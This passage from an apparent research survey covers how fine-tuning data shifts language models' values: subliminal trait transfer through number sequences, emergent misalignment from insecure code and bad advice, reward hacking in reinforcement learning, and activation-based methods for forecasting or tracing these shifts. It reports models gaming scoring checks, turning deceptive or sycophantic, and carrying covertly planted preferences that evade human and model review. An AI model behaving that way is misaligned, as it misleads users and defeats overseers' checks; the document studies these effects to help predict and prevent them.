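1. Give a "teacher" model a trait, for instance with a system prompt to love cats.
2. Have the teacher respond to unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
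3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the requests and responses, without the system prompt.
4. Ask the student about the trait.

After training on data that contained only numbers, the student names cats as its favorite animal more often than before. In the version of this experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), researchers filter out any visible reference to the trait, train the student on 10,000 samples, and test it with 50 questions. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that the number sequences can also strengthen traits related to the teacher's. Schreiber and Goldstein note that Cloud's team transmitted misalignment in the same way.

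The effect is most consistent when the teacher and the student come from the same model. A gradient argument explains why. Let both start from the same weights, and let $\Delta$ be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait. On a number prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how strongly each output responds to each weight. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by $\eta J^{\top}J\Delta$. Multiplying this movement by the teacher's gives

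$$\Delta^{\top}\big(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\big)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ge 0$$

The student never moves in a direction opposed to the teacher's, whatever the prompts are about. If the teacher acquired its trait through a gradient step on some loss, imitating the teacher will also lower that loss for the student, or at worst leave it unchanged, as long as both steps are small.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, illustrates this. Its score for cats is $a$, and the number it writes is $a+b$. The teacher and student both start with both weights at 0. Training the teacher to favor cats raises its $a$ to 1, so it now writes 1 instead of 0. The student trains only on writing 1. Both weights affect the number equally, so one gradient step can raise each to 0.5. The student then writes 1, and its score for cats has risen to 0.5.

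The same weights can play different roles in a network with a different random start. Suppose the student outputs the number $b-a$. Training it to output 1 raises $b$ to 0.5 and lowers $a$ to −0.5, so the same training data reduces its score for cats.

The argument proves less than the experiments found. It covers one small training step and assumes that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs, not a sample of text. It doesn't give the size of the effect, which could be close to zero. It also doesn't apply to different models, so it doesn't rule out transfer between them. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work in which a trait passed between architectures through ordinary language but not through numbers. It also cites a claim that subliminal learning is an artifact of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

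Subliminal learning is the hardest case so far for predicting a model's behavior from the content of its training set. "Ten thousand number sequences" is an accurate summary whether the teacher model that wrote them favored cats or dogs, and a person is unlikely to find out which by reading them more closely. The signal does depend on the exact examples. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers within the responses destroys it. But predicting the numbers' effect also requires knowing which model wrote them and which student model will train on them.

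### The same fine-tuning set in different models

Emergent misalignment also varies greatly with the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models, with 4 billion to 671 billion weights, on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds for each model. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and another model scored each completion from 0 to 10 for alignment. The table shows how many points worse the insecure-code version scored than the secure-code version for the five models with a statistically significant gap on at least one seed.

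| Model | Weights | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B had a significant gap on both seeds, hence the paper's headline figure of 2 models out of 12. That count may understate how common the effect is, because Llama-3.1-70B had a larger average gap than Qwen3-235B but missed the significance threshold on one seed. Because results differed so much between seeds, a forecast for a single run would have a wide margin of error, even for a known model and dataset.

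Larger models tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.67 across the 12 open models and GPT-4o, so size explained about 45% of the variance. The length of training mattered too. Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints during fine-tuning and found that models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task before any significant misalignment appeared. In DeepSeek-V3.1, stopping after 8 of 40 steps kept nearly all of the coding skill and avoided a significant gap. They had no access to checkpoints for GPT-4o, but a much lower learning rate (smaller updates to the weights) removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. However, they counted a checkpoint as safe if its gap was not significant, so they could have missed a small effect.

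Zhang and colleagues found that, in most cases, the lower a model's loss on the narrow training data, the more misaligned it was on other questions. They varied the learning rate schedule to look for a run that fit the data equally well with less misalignment, but found no meaningful exception. This is compatible with the checkpoint results if the loss keeps falling after a model has mastered the task. In that case, two developers could fine-tune the same model on the same examples, both succeed at the task, and end up with models that have different dispositions because one developer trained for longer.

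Bad medical advice affected models much less selectively than insecure code did. It misaligned all 12 of the open models that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, and the misalignment appeared too early to avoid by stopping training once a model had learned most of the task. They attribute this to overlap between dangerous medical advice and test questions about harm. Small models are also vulnerable to such data. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter model on bad medical, financial or sports advice, and 27% to 35% of its answers on other topics were misaligned.

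Even the effect of the educational control depends on the model. Nadaf fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each insecure dataset and found that 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on the plain insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. Betley's team had found more misalignment from the plain code in GPT-4o, but in Qwen the educational version produced, if anything, more.

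### Different kinds of misalignment

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviors separately, including deception, discrimination, flattery and dangerous advice. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. Their score divides the increase in a bad behavior after fine-tuning by the largest increase possible. If a behavior rises from 20% to 60% of answers, the increase is 40 points out of a possible 80, so the score is 0.5.

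Averaged over the same datasets, the score was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Some of the difference between models may have little to do with values. Ministral also lost general ability, which can make its answers look worse, and LoRA leaves much of Qwen3.8-27B's unusual architecture unchanged. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they don't know how much the scores vary with the seed.

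They found no clear relationship with model size, but the largest model in this benchmark has only 70 billion weights. Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation came mostly from models with more than 200 billion, so the two results don't contradict each other.

The separate scores also revealed differences in behavior that earlier tests missed. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave misaligned answers to the original eight questions at an average rate of 0.00, yet the score for discrimination was 0.18. A mathematics dataset also had a rate of 0.00 but raised deception by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behavior. Someone could therefore forecast the overall rate correctly and still be wrong about whether the model would deceive people or discriminate against them.

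### Reward hacking learned from an environment

In all of these experiments, the dataset existed before training began. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found emergent misalignment in reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own training text. Their model learned to reward hack, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring system instead of doing the task, and it became broadly misaligned. Dubiński and colleagues report that further training on human feedback left the model misaligned in some contexts.

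Here the model learns from the environment, which is the combination of tasks and scoring rule. Suppose the task is to write a program that sorts any list, but the scoring system checks only three lists. A model that happens to write out the three correct answers gets full marks, and training makes it more likely to do this again. The task description is harmless and the scoring rule contains no bad example, so a reader could flag only the gap in the checks. Whether the model finds the gap, and how early, depends partly on chance.

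Developers have adapted inoculation to this setting by telling the model during training that reward hacking is allowed. As with the educational control, the aim is to change what the behavior implies without changing the behavior itself. Dubiński and colleagues note that Anthropic has used this method in production training. In their own supervised fine-tuning experiments, however, inoculated models looked aligned on standard questions but were still misaligned when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt, even if it had the opposite meaning.

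### Whether the effects are predictable in hindsight

These results strongly support the claim that the answers in the training data caused the change in disposition. For 12 of their 13 datasets, Domingues and colleagues trained controls on the same prompts with good answers, and the controls scored near zero. The results also count against predicting a disposition from a plain summary of a dataset's content, since datasets with nearly the same summary led to different behavior, and one dataset affected different models very differently.

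Li and colleagues reply that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization and can be predicted from a model's activations before fine-tuning. They ran each model on the training prompts and on 822 test prompts, and measured how far its activations for each test prompt were from the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the test prompts closest to the training data drew the most harmful answers. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the distance does not merely identify prompts that invite harmful answers.

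The team also rewrote bad medical advice and unusual tastes as code, without changing the content. The code versions should be further from ordinary questions and so cause less broad misalignment. Changing the format did reduce misalignment, by an average of 52.5% across the datasets and models tested. This is good evidence for the reply, because the distances suggested the result before the team ran the experiment.

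But the −0.73 correlation overstates how well the method predicts single answers. It compares averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, at whichever layer gave the best correlation. When Li and colleagues paraphrased the test questions or added random tokens, the harmfulness of the answers varied widely and distance barely predicted it. A more basic limitation is that the main distance measure uses only the prompts, so it would be identical for a dataset of bad answers and a control with good answers to the same prompts. It predicts where misalignment will appear in a misaligned model, but not whether a new dataset will cause misalignment.

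Researchers don't yet agree on the mechanism. Nadaf found a small set of directions in the activations that distinguish a reckless speaker from a cautious one. Removing them throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, though the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior. Li and colleagues reject the idea that the model takes on a general evil persona, because models they prompted to be evil did not show the same relationship with distance. Domingues and colleagues note that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training setups, so nobody can yet test them against one another.

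The explanations also don't account for some results. Tan and colleagues' account correctly predicts that a prompt that describes a flaw will reduce its spread, but they did not expect "You write secure code" to bring misalignment back in a model they had inoculated against insecure code. For subliminal learning, the gradient argument explains why a shared starting point helps, but not why the strength of the transfer varies greatly from one animal to another.

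## Predicting value changes from a model's internal response to the data

A summary of a fine-tuning set omits much of what determines its effect, including which model will be trained on it. Researchers can instead run the data through that model before training and examine its activations. If a trait such as flattery corresponds to a direction in the activations, they can measure how far the training answers lie along that direction and predict whether the trait will grow. Researchers have used this approach to find effects that people and language models missed when reading the data. So far, they have ranked the changes more reliably than they have predicted their size.

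### Measuring the push along a trait direction

Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) proposed this use for persona vectors, the trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues later traced through pretraining. Their measure, as Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) present it in *Concept Influence*, compares two answers to each training prompt $x$. One is the training answer $y$, and the other is the answer $y'$ that the model would write itself. If $v$ is the trait direction and $a$ stands for the model's activations, the training example pushes the model along the trait by

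$$v^{\top}\big[a(x,y)-a(x,y')\big]$$

Averaging this over the examples gives a score for the whole dataset.

Suppose a training answer lies at 5 along the flattery direction and the model's own answer lies at 2. The example's push is the difference, 3. If the model's own answer also lies at 5, the push is 0, because the model already flatters that much and has little to learn from the example. A version that needs less compute ignores the model's own answer and would score both examples 5.

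The formula is a rough approximation derived from the influence function. Kowal and colleagues start with a training example's influence on the activation along $v$, rather than on a single output. They then replace the curvature matrix with the identity matrix, which treats the loss as equally curved in every direction, and do the same with a matrix that links changes on training text to changes on test text. This leaves the overlap between $v$ and the example's effect on the activations, and they approximate that effect with the difference between the two answers. Each step discards information about how training works, so only experiments can show whether the formula works.

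According to *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026), Chen's team found strong correlations between these projections and later changes in behavior. But the team had to choose the traits in advance, so a strong correlation for flattery doesn't help predict changes in a trait that nobody thought to measure.

### The values of OLMo 3 at each stage of training

*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* (2026) extends the idea to 265 values at once, from "playfulness & humor" to "mental health sensitivity". The team studied OLMo 3 7B Instruct, whose developers released the data and a checkpoint for every stage of training. They measured its values after pretraining, after two rounds of supervised fine-tuning (one for reasoning, one for following instructions), after direct preference optimization (DPO) on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and after reinforcement learning.

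The measurement used 43,960 queries, each of which forces a choice between two values. For every query, a Claude model had written 14 example answers, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favor of each value. Another language model compared OLMo's answer with these examples and scored it on both values, and the value with the higher score won. The team then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, the kind of formula that ranks chess players from their results. It gives each value a score $s$ so that

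$$P(\text{value } i \text{ beats value } j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)}}$$

A value whose score is 1 point higher should win about 73% of the time.

Such a ranking describes some models much better than others. In *Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, Hua and colleagues (2026) found that similar rankings predicted the winner of new comparisons 88.1% of the time for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Even a perfect forecast of a model's ranking can therefore fail to predict many of its individual choices.

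OLMo's values changed most during instruction fine-tuning and DPO, less during the reasoning stage, and least during reinforcement learning. Values that the team calls safe, such as "trauma responsiveness", rose during instruction fine-tuning, which included data for teaching refusal. During DPO, these values fell and less cautious ones such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" rose, although nobody had designed the preference data to cause these changes.

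Reinforcement learning has no fixed training set, so its small effect on OLMo's values makes them easier to predict from data. The team suspects that the values barely changed in this stage because it rewarded only answers that a program could check. Many developers also reward answers that people or models prefer, so the effect may be larger in other models.

### Predicting the changes before training

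To forecast the changes, the team derived a direction for each value from the example answers. For supervised fine-tuning, they measured the push of each training example with the formula above. For DPO, they used the difference in activations between the chosen and the rejected answer. They averaged the pushes along each of the 265 directions, ranked the values by the result, and compared the ranking with the actual changes after training. They also tried two alternatives, one using gradients and the other using text embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate model produces to represent a text's meaning.

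*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) reports a rank correlation of 0.741 between predicted and actual value changes for OLMo's DPO stage. Most of the paper's correlations were positive, so the predictions were usually better than chance. Activations gave the most consistent results and did best for DPO, while text embeddings did better for supervised fine-tuning. Using 1% of a dataset gave nearly the same predictions as using all of it, which suggests that many examples each contribute a little to the changes.

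That is high for a forecast that requires no training. But *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* calls its prediction results "somewhat inconclusive", and the team suspects its simple approximations may be the reason. The correlations are also hard to interpret because many of the values change together.

### Refusal as a common factor

For some values, nearly all the example answers that express them most strongly are refusals. For instance, a model can show respect for intellectual property by declining to reproduce a song. The team gave each value a refusal score, the share of its strongest example answers that are refusals, and compared these scores with the value rankings of 12 leading commercial models. High-refusal values ranked near the top for Claude models and near the bottom for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Much of a model's apparent value profile may therefore reflect how readily it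 refuses.

This makes a high correlation easier to get. If training only makes a model refuse less, every value that depends on refusal falls in the ranking and the others rise. A forecaster then only needs to know whether refusals will go up or down. The right answer makes all 265 predictions agree with the outcome, while the wrong one produces an equally strong negative correlation. In this case the 265 values supply little more evidence than a single correct prediction, which guessing would get right half the time. The number of separate datasets on which the method works then matters more than the size of any one correlation.

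Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their 0.741 result. Most of the change during DPO came from OLMo becoming less likely to refuse, and they write that their method is "likely just picking up on this simpler latent value". Predicting this fall in refusals from the data alone is still useful because the data's developers had not intended it, but it is a much smaller achievement than predicting changes in 265 values.

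*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* tried to remove the effect of refusals by using new queries that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not refuse, with example answers that contained no refusals. The changes in values still correlated with the original refusal scores, though less strongly, so a broader tendency toward caution seems to link the values even without refusals. In some cases, the forecasts matched the actual changes better than the refusal scores did, so they contained at least some information about other values.

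### Why text embeddings missed the buggy code

One fine-tuning set consisted of buggy code, and training on it lowered some of OLMo's safety-related values. This effect was similar to the emergent misalignment seen after training on insecure code, but milder. The forecast from text embeddings failed here because the text was about ordinary programming, not safety. The forecast from activations correlated moderately with the outcome.

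This difference would be expected if the effect depends on the model as well as the text. A text embedding is the same whichever model will be trained on the data, but the activations come from that model, so they can reflect associations it has already formed, perhaps between faulty code and carelessness in general. The team found a related pattern when they trained Llama 8B on three sets of bad advice, about finance, medicine and sports. All three datasets pushed the model's activations in nearly the same direction among the values, and the fine-tuned models had similar value rankings.

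### Why the forecasts give an order and not a size

The directions for different values overlap heavily, and almost any dataset may push the model along part of what they share. A positive average push along "luxury" therefore doesn't mean that luxury will rise. The team instead compares values with one another and predicts only that those with the largest push will rise most. This cancels the shared part, but it leaves the size of the change unpredicted. The forecasts could not show that the Llama models would become openly misaligned.

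The size of the change also depends on where the model starts. The team trained OLMo on a sample of preference pairs and, in a separate run, on the same pairs with the chosen and rejected answers swapped. Swapping doesn't alter how much the two answers in each pair differ, but the swapped pairs, which favored refusal, changed the model more and in a more predictable way. Making OLMo safer was easier than undoing the safety training it had already received.

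In one case, even the predicted direction was wrong. In a preference dataset meant to teach harmlessness, the chosen answers were safer than the rejected ones, so the prediction from the activations was that OLMo would become safer, but it became less safe. According to the team, the chosen answers were still far less safe than what OLMo would have written itself, and comparing chosen with rejected answers leaves out the model's own answer.

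An average can also hide conflicts within the data. OLMo became safer when the team fine-tuned it on only the safer half of a set of chat transcripts than when they used the whole set. In similar tests, training on only the half that opposed the overall trend produced weaker and less predictable changes.

### Finding shifts that nobody named in advance

All of these methods need a list of traits. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026), a study from the interpretability company Goodfire, starts instead from the concepts that the model itself appears to use. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. Many features respond to something recognizable, such as religious text or the wording of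 a refusal. The researchers grouped related features into clusters and looked for clusters that were more active in chosen answers than in rejected ones, using Dolci, a preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs that was used to train OLMo 3.

They sorted the pairs by the topics of the two answers and then, within each topic, compared how often a feature cluster appeared in the chosen and rejected answers. In an invented example, refusal features appear in 20% of the chosen answers about crime fiction and 60% of the rejected ones, a gap of −40 points. In all other topics they appear in 30% and 35%, a gap of −5 points. The difference is −35 points, so the hypothesis is that training will make the model refuse less when asked for crime fiction. Subtracting the gap in other topics matters because chosen answers tend to be longer, which makes many features more common in them whatever the topic.

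After DPO, the team had the old and new models answer prompts from Dolci and measured how much each feature cluster had changed. This method predicted the changes with an R² of 0.9. A second method, which looks for effects specific to one kind of prompt, had an R² of 0.58. Bhalla and colleagues expected this gap because a typical group of prompts makes up about 0.1% of the data, or about 260 pairs, which may be too small to affect the model noticeably.

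The 0.9 is the best figure for any forecast of this kind, but it compares feature clusters within one model and one dataset, so it doesn't measure how well the method would distinguish the effects of two datasets. The test prompts also came from the training data, and the prediction and the measurement used the same features. A model can change as predicted on such prompts and still behave unexpectedly in a different setting.

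Independent tests supported some of the hypotheses. The feature clusters pointed to pairs in which the chosen answer complied with an unsafe request, often one framed as fiction, and the rejected answer refused. On standard safety tests, the model refused fewer harmful requests after DPO than before, as did three other models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* found the same loss of caution in OLMo.

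The method also found behaviors that hardly anyone would have tested for. In one group of pairs, the chosen answer is fan fiction about characters who pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, and after DPO the model readily wrote such stories. Ai2, which develops OLMo, points out that nobody first had to define this as a behavior to monitor. Goodfire writes in *Predictive Data Debugging* that it had expected DPO to increase flattery in general and was surprised when its tests showed almost no change. Flattery increased only toward people with pseudo-profound theories about physics. Goodfire is building the method into a product, so it has a reason to emphasize the successes.

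To use this method, a developer needs the preference pairs, the model that will train on them and a sparse autoencoder for that model. The developer doesn't need a list of suspected behaviors, but someone must still read the flagged examples and decide which shifts are unwelcome.

The team could not always prevent a behavior even when they knew which pairs predicted it. They tried to block four of the prompt-specific behaviors, and only one, inventing web links on sensitive topics, fell by a statistically significant amount. Filtering out the questionable fan fiction only partly removed the behavior, probably because the earlier fine-tuning data contained a much larger group of similar stories, so other preference pairs could strengthen what the model had already learned.

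A small share of the training data can have a large effect on a model's behavior. Bhalla and colleagues rewrote the fine-tuning answers for 5% of prompts to mention goblins, and added preference pairs that favored goblins for another 5%. About half of the resulting model's answers to unrelated benchmark questions mentioned goblins.

### Simulating the training with Data2Behavior

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the name Data2Behavior for the task of predicting unintended behavior before training. Their method aims to predict the actual rate of such behavior. They run the untrained model on every training example and average the activations at each example's last token. They then multiply this average by a coefficient $\alpha$ and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions. The answers are meant to resemble those of the trained model.

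The fine-tuning sets were designed to covertly instill a preference for a target (a certain animal, place or politician), in the style of subliminal learning, and all visible references to the target were removed. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in them. The table gives the percentage of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target as its favorite.

| Target | Before training | Predicted | After training |
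|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 25.8 | 30.0 |
| United Kingdom | 5.4 | 13.0 | 11.2 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 22.0 | 98.4 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 83.0 | 3.4 |

The first two predictions are close. For Reagan, the method gets the direction right but misses nearly all of the increase, and for New York it predicts a rise when the rate fell sharply. The average error over the four targets is 40.5 points, compared with 46 for predicting no change. Most of the New York drop was unrelated to the hidden preference, because fine-tuning on ordinary data brought the rate down to 0.8%.

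The safety results are similar. Training on harmless instructions raised the rate of unsafe answers from 40.75% to 44.85%, while the method predicted 52.1%. Across two instruction datasets and two code datasets, its average error was 4.0 percentage points, compared with 4.2 for predicting no change. These figures support the claim that activations contain a signal that readers of the data miss, but not the use of the method to forecast a rate.

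The choice of $\alpha$ is part of the problem. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and took what they call the best result. For both instruction datasets, this was the highest rate among the values they list, not the one closest to the outcome. Since $\alpha=0$ reproduces the untrained model, taking the highest rate can never predict a fall. Larger values don't help with cases like Reagan either, because the model starts to produce nonsense at about $\alpha=3$.

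The method takes between a tenth and just over a quarter of the time needed for fine-tuning. Four examples from the Reagan dataset were enough to produce a rise from 9.4% to 15.6%, but every example in that dataset carried the bias, and Wang and colleagues expect mixed data to be harder. A developer also has to know which behavior to ask about, and nobody who looked at the Reagan data would have had a reason to ask the model for its favorite leader.

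### Tracing a behavior back and retraining without its source

The same comparison of activations can also help trace an observed behavior back to the data responsible. Xiao and Aranguri found that DPO had introduced a flaw in OLMo 2 7B, an earlier OLMo model. The model refused certain harmful requests but sometimes complied if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". On 120 requests of this kind, with 100 answers each, it gave a harmful answer 7.63% of the time, up from close to zero before DPO.

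To find the source of the flaw, they took 150 prompts that triggered it and averaged the difference in activations between a harmful and a harmless answer. They then ranked all 378,341 preference pairs by how closely the activation difference between the chosen and rejected answers aligned with the direction of that average. Many of the top pairs contained a harmful request for which automatic grading had rated compliance above refusal.

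Xiao and Aranguri tested the ranking by repeating DPO with the top 30,000 pairs removed, or with the chosen and rejected answers in those pairs swapped. The table shows the resulting percentage of harmful answers for their method and three others.

| How the 30,000 pairs were chosen | Pairs removed | Answers swapped |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 6.67 | 4.96 |
| Gradient-based attribution | 5.78 | 2.51 |
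| Toxicity ratings from a language model | 3.61 | 3.73 |
| Activation differences | 2.86 | 1.66 |

Removing the pairs cut the rate of harmful answers by about 62%, and swapping their answers cut it by 78%. This is direct evidence that the pairs caused much of the behavior. Grosse and colleagues could not show the same for the passages about Hal.

Swapping random pairs also lowered the rate, by 35%, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the 78% reduction. The paper's error bars cover only the choice of test prompts, not the noise added by retraining. Removing 3,000, 12,000 and 30,000 random pairs gave rates of 6.78%, 8.18% and 6.67%, a spread of 1.5 points with no clear trend. The activation method's advantage over toxicity ratings when removing 30,000 pairs is only half that spread, and the toxicity ratings did better when removing 3,000. The activation method costs much less, at about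 $30 for the whole dataset compared with $500.

Kowal and colleagues propose Concept Influence, which keeps the curvature matrix that the simple projection leaves out. They compared the two on four fine-tuning sets, each half benign and half misaligned, by removing the examples each method scored highest and retraining. Removing the examples chosen by Concept Influence reduced an "evil" score the most on every dataset. The simple projections did nearly as well when the training data resembled the test questions, as with bad medical advice, but were unreliable on mathematics problems with faulty solutions. The projections took 57 to 142 seconds per thousand examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170.

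In the same experiments, training only on the top 10 to 20% of examples could make a model more evil than training on the full set. For insecure code, the evil score was about 1 out of 100 after training on the full set and roughly ten times as high after training on only the top examples. Both sets contained the harmful examples, so counting them would not have predicted the difference.

### Why the most influential examples don't predict the outcome

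Some training example will always rank as the most influential for a behavior, so finding it doesn't by itself explain the behavior. *Where Do LLM Values Come From?* gives an example in which OLMo began to affirm a user's psychotic beliefs after DPO. The top-ranked preference pair favored going along with a request over refusing it, which seems to explain the change, but the bottom-ranked pair favored refusal. The ranking doesn't explain why the first kind of pair outweighed the second.

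Forecasting a value change requires the total effect of all the examples. Suppose one dataset contains a single example that pushes toward flattery by 10 and a hundred that push against it by 0.2 each. The total is −10, so flattery should fall despite the one very influential example. In a second dataset, a hundred examples push toward flattery by 0.1 each. No example stands out, but the total is +10, so flattery should rise. These totals assume that the effects add up, which the experiments with half-datasets and swapped answers give reason to doubt.

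Attribution can also come too late to serve as a forecast. Xiao and Aranguri built their direction from harmful answers that OLMo 2 gave after DPO, so they could not have ranked the preference pairs this way before training the model.

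## Forecasting misalignment by reading the fine-tuning data

Predicting misalignment from activations requires access to a model's internals, which the developers of proprietary models such as GPT-4.1 don't give to outsiders. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead have a language model read and assess the fine-tuning data. A simple formula converts this assessment into the probability that training will make a particular model misbehave in a particular way. The forecasts are well above chance, but part of their accuracy comes from records of earlier training runs rather than the fine-tuning data.

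### The question and its answer key

Each forecasting question covers one target model, one set of fine-tuning data, and one failure mode, which is a kind of misbehavior such as deception or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The forecaster gives the probability that fine-tuning the target on that data will increase the failure mode by more than harmless training would.

To measure actual misalignment, Chen and colleagues built 200 multiple-choice questions for each failure mode. Each question has four options, and exactly one shows the failure. In one sycophancy question, a user asks whether putting their entire savings into high-risk investments is smart, and the misaligned option praises their instinct. A model answers every question 20 times, before and after fine-tuning, and its misalignment rate is the percentage of misaligned answers.

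A failure mode "emerges" if its rate rises by a statistically significant amount and by more than a threshold based on the model's benign drift, which is how much the rate moves after harmless fine-tuning. To measure benign drift, the team fine-tuned each model on six sets of accurate answers about subjects such as astronomy and law. The threshold is the average of these six changes plus $K$ times their standard deviation. The team chose $K$ separately for each model so that changes from harmless fine-tuning would exceed the threshold at most 5% of the time. If the average change is 0.2 percentage points, the standard deviation is 0.4 and $K$ is 2, the threshold is 1 point. A statistically significant rise from 3% to 5% would then count, but one from 3% to 3.8% would not.

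The resulting benchmark, AlignmentForecastBench, has over 5,000 questions about 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 failure modes. Ten of the datasets each contain 1,000 deliberately flawed answers, all with the same kind of flaw in the same domain. In the journalism set, for instance, the assistant claims to have done research it never did. Six others are harmless. The remaining 16 come from two real post-training corpora, Dolci and UltraChat, with flawed answers making up between 0 and 50% of the examples.

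For the test, the team held out the five most capable models and nine datasets. A forecaster could learn from the 12 weaker models but had to predict how the stronger ones would respond to new data. This gave 426 test questions, and the failure mode emerged in 95 of them (22%). Six of the nine held-out datasets are versions of UltraChat, which limits how varied the new data is.

### Scoring a probability forecast

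Chen and colleagues use three measures of accuracy, which a small invented example can illustrate.

| Case | Forecast | Did the failure mode emerge? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | Yes |
| B | 30% | Yes |
| C | 40% | No |
| D | 20% | No |
| E | 10% | No |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen "yes" case has a higher forecast than a randomly chosen "no" case. Of the six such pairs here, only B and C are in the wrong order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

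The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, so lower is better. Here it is (0.09 + 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01)/5 = 0.158. Halving every forecast would make the probabilities worse and raise the Brier score to 0.24, but the AUROC would stay at 0.83 because the ranking would not change.

Balanced accuracy treats each forecast as a yes or a no and averages the success rates on the "yes" cases and the "no" cases. With a cutoff of 50%, the forecaster gets one of two "yes" cases and all three "no" cases right, so its balanced accuracy is 75%. Always answering "no" would be right in 60% of these cases, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%.

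The benchmark needs this correction because 78% of its test answers are "no". The imbalance also makes a low Brier score easy to get. Forecasting 22% for every question, without looking at the dataset or the model, would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. That is a better baseline than 0.25, the score from always forecasting 50%.

### How well the forecasters did

The team first asked 17 frontier language models directly for a probability. Each model received a definition of the failure mode, sample test questions, 100 training examples and the target model's misalignment rates before fine-tuning. Their AUROCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65. GPT-5.6 Sol had a balanced accuracy of 48.8%, and Claude Fable 5 had 51.0%. Giving two of the better forecasters 200 or 350 training examples instead of 100 didn't help.

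The best method, which Chen and colleagues call the decomposed forecaster, combines four signals with a fitted formula. The table compares it with several alternatives. Inkling is an open model that the team fine-tuned to make these forecasts.

| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| The same 22% for every question | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| Inkling, before fine-tuning | 0.553 | 0.190 |
| Inkling, fine-tuned on past outcomes | 0.682 | 0.165 |
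| How often each failure mode emerged in the past | 0.713 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four signals | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Decomposed forecaster | 0.801 | 0.134 |

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well as the decomposed forecaster when given the same signals, but its probabilities were worse than predicting 22% for every case. The team acknowledges that the prompted models were at a disadvantage because they were given the rule for emergence but not the numerical threshold for each target model, while the decomposed forecaster learned from outcomes that already reflected that threshold.

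The decomposed forecaster's squared error is about 23% lower than that of the constant forecast, a moderate improvement. Its balanced accuracy is 69.7%. If it were equally accurate on failures and non-failures, it would flag roughly 66 of the 95 failures in the test and give about 100 false alarms, so only about 40% of its warnings would be right. A warning might justify a closer look at a dataset, but it is not enough to reject one.

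Its AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.03 if the 426 questions were independent, but many share a dataset or a model. When the team repeated the procedure with 200 random choices of held-out models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90.

Forecasts also improved when the prompted models were given the results of fine-tuning weaker models on the same dataset. AUROC for three frontier forecasters rose from 0.57–0.64 to 0.72–0.76, and results from a single weaker model provided most of the gain. As in DataDecide, a small training run was more informative than a description of the data. The decomposed forecaster did better still without any training run on the new dataset.

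### Models that forecast themselves

The team also asked each target model to predict its own response to the data. This draws on work by Binder, Chua and colleagues, who investigated whether language models can use introspection to learn facts about themselves that they could not infer from their training data. A model that can do this might predict the effects of its own fine-tuning better than an outsider could.

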